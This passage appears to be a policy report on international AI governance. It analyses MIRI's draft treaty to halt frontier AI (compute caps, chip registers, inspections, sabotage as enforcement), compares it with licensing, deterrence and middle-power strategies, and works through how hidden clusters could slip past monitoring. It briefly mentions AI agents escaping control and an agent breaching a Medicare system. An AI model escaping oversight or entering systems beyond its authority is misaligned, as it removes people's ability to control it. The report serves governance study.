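| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and inspectors' written approval |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

In the middle band, a developer would show its code and data to inspectors and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site, and either could refuse permission.

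The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, 38 times the limit. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text could have at most about 11 billion parameters. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the technical body that administers the agreement could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

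Article V deals with hardware, because a developer could otherwise train models in secret. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold is roughly a 47th of the computing power that the American rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence. Within 120 days, each party must move all such clusters to declared sites and register every chip's location and type, with serial numbers where available. It must update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

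Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers research on better AI chips and on methods of training one model across many small sites. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain legal.

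### Enforcement by two governments

The United States and China would initially be the only members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus. The technical body would do the daily work under a director-general. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days unless the Council agreed. The Council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other parties.

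Under the MIRI draft, a party that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves, the host has 24 hours to open the site, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's council votes against it. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this weakness by letting both countries use their satellites and spies, and by forbidding either to interfere with the other's.

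A prohibited training run could also finish before the accused party has to explain itself. The draft gives that party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, in about three days, assuming they ran at 40% of their theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers. The draft therefore allows for devices that would let the Council switch chips off remotely, but nobody has yet built a version secure enough to rely on.

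If sanctions and diplomacy fail, Article XII authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and the other parties agree not to retaliate. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but this reading is contested because the Charter refers to a state under armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. A country that never signed the treaty could treat a strike on its data centre as an act of war.

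### Staying out, leaving and lifting the halt

Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could still rent computing power from monitored sites. The United States now uses its chip controls as leverage over China. Under the agreement, both powers would use such controls to penalise countries that stay out. Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which international inspectors visit Taiwanese sites although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

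A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to Protective Actions. The authors know of no earlier treaty with exit terms this strict.

The draft has no end date, and the halt might last decades. The accompanying paper suggests conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. But these conditions are not in the articles. The limits would legally remain until both the United States and China agreed to relax them, so either could prolong the halt after the other had concluded it was safe to resume.

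### Why a fixed cap gets weaker

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued under a fixed cap on training compute, a training run at the cap could match one that needed three times as much compute a year earlier. After four years, it could match one that initially needed 81 times as much.

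The table also shows the effect on small clusters. Sixteen H100s using 8-bit numbers at half their theoretical speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes them two years.

| Years under the cap | Efficiency gain | A 10^24 FLOP run, in today's terms | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 × 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 | 3 × 10^24 | 8 months |
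| 2 | 9 | 9 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 3 | 27 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27 days |
| 4 | 81 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 9 days |

By the fourth year, a developer at the legal limit could train a model better than Llama 3.1 405B, and anyone with an unregistered cluster could do in nine days training that was supposed to take two years under the treaty.

One remedy is to lower the cap. Keeping AI abilities constant would require lowering it to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP by the fourth year. The limit on unregistered hardware would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. That is less computing power than a single high-end gaming card has, so inspectors would have to monitor home computers.

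The other remedy is to slow the gains themselves, so the draft restricts the research that produces them. If restrictions reduced the yearly improvement to 20%, efficiency would only about double in four years. But progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, so one leaked discovery could undo almost two years of falling caps.

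### What inspectors can count

Compute is the natural starting point for verification. Inspectors can measure it, and few companies have enough of it to matter, according to the United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) tests several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that states could verify some with existing hardware but would have to invest heavily in equipment to verify others.

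The largest sites are hard to hide because of their size. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 58,000 American homes. Sixteen H100s draw 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. To find smaller clusters, governments would rely on sales records, reporting requirements and police powers, which work only if the government wants to find the chips.

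At a declared site, inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. They could use several methods together:

- Slower cables between chips would allow a site to run existing models but not to train large new ones, because training with current methods needs much more communication.
- Cameras, seals and power meters would show whether someone had moved chips or changed how heavily they were working.
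- Inspectors could rerun a random sample of the jobs that an operator had declared and compare the results.

Sampling can detect even rare falsification. If an operator had falsified 1% of its declared jobs, inspectors who reran 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). But they would miss secret work run on chips that aren't in the register.

Devices built into chips could eventually replace many of these visits. The draft estimates that versions able to withstand a capable government will take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, which military and intelligence agencies would resist. The draft offers these agencies less intrusive checks, but other parties may see the exception as a loophole.

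### Research that leaves few traces

Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), an AI governance workshop paper by one of the draft treaty's authors, lists 28 possible measures and says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. The paper cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone own without registering, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

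However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret team would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful, and using more chips would make the team easier to detect.

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI review of code, checks before publication |
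| Registered chips | 5 | Inspecting training code, running only approved models |
| Spread of research tools and methods | 3 | Securing algorithms, data and models able to do AI research |

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the measures against secret projects. A US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for an informant's family. Lie detectors rank near the bottom because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

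Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier, which is few enough to monitor for now. Criminal penalties would probably persuade most of them to stop. Scher estimates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

Automation makes that guess less certain. By the time an agreement took effect, AI systems might do much or all of this research, and a government can't interview or imprison a program that anyone can copy. Inspectors might then have to read people's requests to existing models, or allow only approved models to run. The 2025 draft assumes that the models available at the time were too weak to require such measures, so a version written now would have to be more intrusive.

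American law is another obstacle. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", the kind of advance censorship that US courts are most reluctant to allow. Nuclear secrecy law already restricts some privately produced information, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether that law is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works.

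### How the purpose decides the exit

Parties can agree to halt AI development for different reasons, and the reason determines when they should resume it. An agreement to give hospitals time to repair their software could last a fixed number of months. An agreement to prevent loss of control can't have a fixed end date, because nobody knows how long the alignment research will take. If one party signed to protect jobs and another to prevent extinction, they might disagree for years about whether the treaty had achieved its purpose.

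*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of earlier security and environmental treaties. None of these treaties set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The exit terms mainly dealt with states that wanted to leave early.

Each way of ending an AI agreement creates its own incentives. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the time preparing to develop AI rapidly afterward. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might reject its judgement, and companies would have a large financial stake in its decision. A precise technical goal would be clearer, but developers might meet it without making AI much safer.

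Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would last for a fixed period while a new organisation, founded at the start, works out the conditions for safe development. Parties could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This postpones the hardest question, but the parties could then answer it with several more years of evidence.

The two proposals also differ on how much notice a party must give before withdrawing. Finke suggests four months, the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. If a country outside the agreement started to build one, a party could then leave in time to stay ahead. MIRI's 12 months are instead meant to give the remaining parties time to disarm the one that is leaving. A government would prefer Finke's terms to MIRI's if it feared a rival more than the technology itself.

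### What older treaties can teach

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article, but accept that a precedent shows only that states once agreed to something similar. The closest model for the chip register is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. Commercial operators tolerate this monitoring, which suggests that data centres could too.

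Plutonium is easier to monitor than frontier AI. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms are enough for a bomb, and that amount stays the same, whereas better software can greatly reduce the computing power needed to train a dangerous model in just a few years. Stolen plutonium also leaves a gap in the accounts, while a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Despite these advantages, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared sites and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991.

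The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record by ordinary standards. Most countries have not built nuclear weapons, though India, Pakistan and Israel built them without ever joining the treaty, and North Korea built them after withdrawing. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI treaty with four such exceptions would be a complete failure.

American and Soviet arms-control treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for 13 years of inspections, and the 1991 START treaty required each side to share flight data from its missile tests. These treaties covered weapons that governments owned and civilians did not buy, whereas a cap on AI would cost private companies a large market. The treaties also show how easily limits can lapse. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of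 violating it, and New START, the last treaty in the series, expired in February 2026.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better guide to research restrictions, but its record is discouraging. It took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in laboratories that looked civilian. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This supports Scher's emphasis on whistleblowers, but waiting 14 years for one would be far too long in AI.

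The Montreal Protocol is a model for bringing in reluctant countries because it restricted trade with those that stayed out and gave poorer members extra time and money to comply. Violations could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists measured an unexpected rise in emissions of a banned gas, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Secret AI research leaves no atmospheric trace that a third country could measure. Refrigerator makers could also switch to other gases, while a company that wants a more capable general model has no harmless substitute.

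### Licensing and audits

A licensing regime would let development continue under supervision. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders and independent auditors can verify. Governments could require a licence at three stages identified in a Lawfare analysis: setting up the hardware, training the model and deploying it. The campaign group ControlAI proposes that holders of a compute licence track their hardware and identify their customers.

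Auditors would then check whether developers met their conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded assurance levels, so that a government would know how much an audit could prove. The lowest level would apply to frontier AI generally, and the next level would be a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The proposal also calls for many more auditors and for someone to oversee them.

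The main weakness of licensing is that somebody has to recognise a dangerous model in time. Scher and colleagues object that regulators don't know how to align superintelligence any better than developers do, so they could license a model that causes a disaster. An auditor would also see only the companies that had applied for a licence.

Supporters can answer that a licence can be refused, and that an existing regime could tighten quickly if evidence of danger appeared. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, proposes making this tightening automatic. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty would pause development once AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Wagman (2026) similarly favours shared warning signs with enforceable brakes in *The U.S. and China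 will never trust each other on AI*.

A treaty that pauses development only after a model fails a safety test would keep more of AI's benefits than an immediate halt, but it relies on tests giving warning before harm occurs. There is limited reason to expect this, since AI safety institutes currently need developers' permission to test closed models before release. A pause on further training would also come too late if a model could already do dangerous research by the time it failed a test.

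### A joint laboratory

Governments could instead build the most advanced AI together and forbid everyone else to try. With no competitors, their joint laboratory could spend years on safety without losing a race. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a narrower version, a public-private partnership among American allies, combined with an international inspectorate and a chip agreement modelled on the NPT. A partnership without China might slow the race among allies but speed up the race with China.

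*A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a forum post about an earlier draft, argues against exempting a multinational laboratory from a compute cap, because an AI system that nobody knows how to control can escape from an international team as easily as from a company. The best reply is to build the laboratory later. MIRI's conditions for lifting the halt include a globally monitored project that would start only after researchers had solved the main alignment problems.

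Control of the laboratory would be just as contentious, because whoever directed it could dominate everyone else if it succeeded. In 1946 the United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. A voting rule that prevented any one member from taking over the laboratory might help, but it could not prevent a member from copying the model weights and leaving. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared such a monopoly with non-proliferation and verification regimes and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

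### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a balance in which no state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, because each expects its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and finally by bombing data centres. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive.

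A bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary training run, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 large AI projects are such bids, and that intelligence agencies flag 90% of the bids and 5% of the other projects. They would flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects. If states attacked every flagged project, almost three quarters of their targets would be harmless, and each mistaken strike could start a war between nuclear powers. Sabotage would also do little against a small team whose breakthrough was a better algorithm.

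Defenders of the idea can reply that the threat exists even if unwritten, and that clear red lines would make mistakes rarer. Inspections would help even more. If they cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, about 79% of the flagged projects would be real bids. Deterrence therefore works better as a backstop for an agreement than as a replacement for one. MIRI's draft is designed this way, with registers and inspectors first and sabotage as a last resort.

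### Whether anyone would sign

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, damage to financial markets and the end of the American technological lead. For example, patients might wait longer for a treatment that a more capable general model would have found. They answer that existing models and specialised medical research could continue, but this recovers only part of the loss. The agreement is worth these drawbacks if the risk of extinction is anywhere near 10%, but it is much harder to justify if the risk is one in a million.

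Critics also fear that the treaty would strengthen authoritarian governments, since it would require them to track researchers and supervise every large data centre. Its proponents reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people at a private company. That is a strong argument against the race, but the two governments with a veto over the world's AI would still not be accountable to anyone else.

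*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. MIRI's draft might do that, because American companies could keep running closed models trained far above the cap, while Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents. Salib proposes that Washington be prepared to threaten "throttling", and to give it up in return for a mutual deal on the pace of AI. The threat might persuade China to negotiate, but a government that signs under pressure has more reason to cheat.

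A government's temptation to cheat would depend on what it believes about superintelligence. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, by a co-author of the draft treaty, points out that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner too. A government that was sure of this would hold back whatever its rival did. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for the US and China. But a government that thinks it can align the system, or that the danger is exaggerated, still has a reason to cheat. The treaty needs inspectors mainly for such governments.

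Support for slowing AI development has grown since MIRI published its draft. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Neither the letter nor the poll endorses a halt lasting decades, and voters who want a slower pace may not want Chinese inspectors in the United States.

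MIRI also outlines a gradual route to its treaty. The first stage includes a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The paper also recommends hotlines between the two governments, and the September incident channel may become one. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with American regulation instead. It argues that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less advanced American models to learn from or steal. If so, the United States could begin before China signed anything, though it would still need an agreement to keep China from eventually overtaking it.

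## Options for countries without a frontier developer

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal from countries that use frontier AI but have no company able to train it. Five days earlier, in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre had argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, in which the leaders made three requests:

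- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

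The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing but did not promise to pass laws requiring it. Testing before release would also have missed OpenAI's Medicare agent. Australia's prime minister signed the call two days after his office learned of the breach. The proposed institution would go further by giving governments without a developer a part in the discussions when a model develops a dangerous ability. Currently, they usually learn of it from a company's announcement.

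According to the launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries signed. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. By the next day the list covered 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

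Critics in Norway called the appeal toothless. In Eriksen (2026), *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, the AI professor Morten Goodwin pointed out that Støre's signature does not control what an American company develops, but said such appeals may help in the long run. The law professor Malcolm Langford called it a promise to want to make rules, without obligations or sanctions. Støre accepts that international control can't succeed without the United States and China.

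France, Japan and Britain, which had not joined the September call, moved closer to it in November by signing the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The declaration lists the call among the efforts that led to it. The call had requested mandatory testing and a new institution, but the Paris signatories agreed only to support testing where appropriate and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch government's copy of the declaration shows that they went further than the call on two points. They promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognised that laws should settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

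Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November, it signed a statement with Britain on sharing methods for testing models, among other things. The statement is not legally binding, but Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reported that the two governments intend to add a more detailed memorandum of understanding. British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain next leads the G20.

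### Seven levers and their limits

A country that cannot train a frontier model still controls things that developers want, most obviously access to its customers. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. Four weeks later OpenAI restored the service, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. OpenAI could make these changes easily, but a small country that demanded a two-month delay to every release would be more likely to lose the service. A small country can also share the leverage of a larger market, as Norway does. The EU's AI Act is set to become Norwegian law, according to *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway*, a page from Havtil, the country's offshore safety regulator. Norway benefits from the EU's size but has no vote on the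 rules.

A few countries control a bottleneck in the chip supply chain, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. Using this leverage can weaken it. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea looked for other suppliers and helped its own companies make the chemicals, and Japan eased the controls in 2023. This leverage is also an awkward way to make models safer. ASML sells to chipmakers such as TSMC, which make chips for designers such as Nvidia, which sell them to the companies that train models. A Dutch condition about testing would have to be passed on through three sales to reach a developer.

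In some places, land and electricity are scarce enough that the host country can set conditions on new data centres. Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, and when it resumed in 2022, it chose operators partly for their energy efficiency. A host could similarly require operators to report large training runs. But while Singapore was limiting approvals, developers built in Johor, just across the Malaysian border, and a host that imposed safety conditions would also risk losing projects to its neighbours. Countries with spare clean power have slightly more leverage. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway cited clean energy among their strengths and agreed to explore secure hosting for public computing.

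Governments are also customers. In February 2025 Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from official devices, citing security risks. The ban protected government data but gave DeepSeek little reason to change its models, because it had few official customers to lose. Even a large contract would give a government limited influence. A government that bought AI subscriptions for 200,000 officials at $360 a year each would spend $72 million, or 0.36% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion. A contract of that size will not change how the company trains its next model, but it might be enough to win a clause that requires the company to report, within 24 hours, any of its own agents that enters a public system.

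A small country that is skilled at testing AI can gain influence that its market would not give it. Singapore ran the testing institutes' joint exercise in ten languages, and now plans to update its list of global research priorities for AI safety and develop more practical testing tools, according to Digital Watch. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared the work with setting safe distances behind the Airbus A380, whose wake can destabilize smaller aircraft. Regulators had to measure those distances under different conditions, which took time. This option is limited because even Britain's institute can test a closed model before release only if the developer agrees.

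Norway has a record of bringing governments together without the great powers. In 2007 it started talks on banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after negotiations at the United Nations stalled. In May 2008, 107 countries adopted a treaty. The United States, China and Russia did not join, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. The treaty still led many members to destroy their stockpiles. An AI treaty of this kind would have less direct effect, since its members would have no frontier models to give up.

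Domestic defences are the option that depends least on other countries' consent. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, two months after Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw it used. Faster patching would have prevented most of the damage, regardless of who wrote the attack. AI makes it harder to patch in time because it shortens the period between the discovery of a flaw and its use. Britain issued guidance in 2024 that asks sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders and customers to guard against biological misuse. The guidance is voluntary, and a pathogen made in a country without such checks could still reach Britain.

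Norway is trying to strengthen its own defences. Urke (2026) reports in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the country is drafting an AI safety strategy while researchers warn of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. The Norwegian government has also announced a stronger national effort against AI-enabled fraud, but its *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process* says Norway "cannot do this alone" because fraud crosses borders.

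### National computers, pooled projects or foreign models

When Anthropic withdrew its best models in June 2026, foreign customers had no say in whether the models would return. Nordic and Baltic ministers have since adopted a joint statement about relying too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. One remedy is to build computing capacity at home, which several governments began doing well before 2026.

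Public AI programmes have small budgets compared with those of AI companies. Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's computing power, planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. The table compares that one-year figure with the full announced budgets of four public programmes, most of which run for several years.

| Programme | Announced budget | Approximate value in dollars | Share of Microsoft's one-year plan |
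|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's sovereign compute strategy (2024) | C$2 billion | $1.5 billion | 2% |
| India's AI mission (2024) | 104 billion rupees | $1.25 billion | 2% |
| Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer (2025) | £225 million | $0.3 billion | 0.4% |
| EU fund for AI "gigafactories" (2025) | €20 billion | $21 billion | 26% |

China is also far ahead of these programmes. Its AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, up 48%, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House.

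The British supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. At 40% of their theoretical speed, they would need about 200 days to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, and nobody else could use the machine during that time. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released a smaller open model, Apertus, with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of what Meta had used more than a year earlier. Apertus was not a frontier model, but researchers can inspect its code and training data, which few commercial developers allow.

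Countries can close more of the gap by pooling money. The EU's gigafactories are meant to hold about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. But the countries have to agree on where to build, who gets computing time and who may see the resulting weights. They would depend less on American models, but they would still be subject to American export policy because the chips would come mainly from Nvidia.

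Countries that pool resources to build a frontier model could also make cross-border risk worse. They would face the same pressure to release early as other developers, and any agreement to slow down would need the consent of one more party. But a public laboratory could let outside evaluators see its work and give its member countries experts who understand how these systems fail. It would not need to build the largest model to provide that expertise.

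The third option is to rely on foreign models and prepare for interruptions. A government can use a closed American model for most work and keep an open-weight model on its own servers as a backup. The backup would be only months behind the frontier, but the government would have to test and monitor it itself. For most countries, a computer large enough to do this testing and monitoring, and to keep hospitals and tax offices running in an emergency, looks like better value than trying to catch up with Microsoft.

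### Joining Pax Silica

A country worried about its supplies can also join a bloc such as Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Ten partners, including the EU, Chile and Panama, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Taiwan endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

The practical benefits are modest so far. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department plans to fund three projects, with $1 million to $50 million each, for a system that verifies where chips and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs. It would begin with a trial in Panama's ports, and other members could join if the trial works. Records from such a system might one day help inspectors identify who holds large numbers of chips, although the group's purpose is trade.

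Membership in Pax Silica does not commit the United States to keep supplying its partners. Singapore was among the first signatories, yet in November 2026 the Commerce Department still listed it among five countries that need licences for advanced chips. The group also does not deal with model safety. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The article leaves the agreement's connection to Pax Silica unclear.

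Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, and its president signed the September call. Because it lies between Russia and China, Kazakhstan may be safer taking part in three initiatives with few obligations than in one that requires loyalty.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers are countries with some economic or diplomatic weight but far less than the United States or China. In January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at Davos that they should cooperate on AI to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies. According to Digital Watch's summary of a panel in Delhi the next month, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe proposed that they pool resources and jointly use their markets, moral influence and new kinds of regulation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute,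 which campaigns for a slowdown, added that the rest of the world has more people and more economic power than the leading AI countries.

Tallinn's figures are accurate. Countries other than the United States and China have almost four fifths of the world's people and more than half of its economic output, but only about a tenth of the known AI supercomputing power. The 20 countries that backed the September call when it launched produce roughly 15% of world output. That share is large enough for a developer to care about, provided those countries want the same thing.

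Countries have more leverage over a frontier developer when they adopt a common rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year in each of 20 similar countries, and meeting one set of testing rules costs $500 million a year. If only one country adopts such rules, the developer leaves. If all 20 adopt the same rules, the developer stays, because it can spend $500 million to keep $2 billion in revenue. But if each country writes its own version, compliance costs $10 billion, and the developer has as much reason to leave all 20 as it had to leave one.

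The same example shows how a coalition could fail. A developer could offer a member early access to its next model, or a new data centre, in return for dropping the rules. The first few departures would do little harm, because the remaining members would still form a market worth more than the cost of the tests. Once fewer than five members remained, the developer would do better to leave that market. Each government may therefore believe its own exit won't matter, until too many have left. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that middle powers are already less willing to adopt strict rules because they are anxious about access to frontier technology.

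Southeast Asia has one of the few standing groups, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia set up in 2025 while chairing ASEAN, the region's association. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, wants institutions that outlast individual governments, and the ability to enforce standards so that the standards are not merely "strong on paper". For now his main concerns include fraud, scams and deepfakes. A network that handles those well would have the staff and contacts to deal with an escaped AI agent, even if that was not its original purpose.

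### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits can overcome these obstacles. They argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis, when inaction is worse than cooperation, and that governments should therefore have plans ready. The crisis might be a financial collapse, the misuse of an autonomous weapon or an AI system escaping control.

One paper compares three earlier emergencies. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international rules for banks. The paper argues that this happened because the crisis hurt all the major powers, experts understood what had gone wrong, and institutions with enough authority already existed. The WannaCry ransomware attack strengthened national cybersecurity agencies, partly because it was small enough for technical experts to handle without a summit. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the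 official count, yet governments blamed one another, competed for vaccines and built little that would help in the next emergency.

One proposal is to draft agreements in advance, in separate parts that governments can combine to suit the emergency. It follows the example of the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American officials had a draft of that amendment ready years before other governments would accept it. The AI drafts would set red lines and an agreed response to crossing them. They would also give testing institutes a formal role in emergencies and provide for developers to have tested procedures for shutting a model down.

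A middle power can do much of the preparation for an international agreement on AI incidents with lawyers and engineers, without advanced chips. A short draft might require a developer's home government to warn an affected country within 24 hours, preserve the AI agent's logs and order the company to suspend the model. Norway or Singapore could circulate the draft now, test it in exercises with a few partners, and offer it to the United States and China after the next serious accident.

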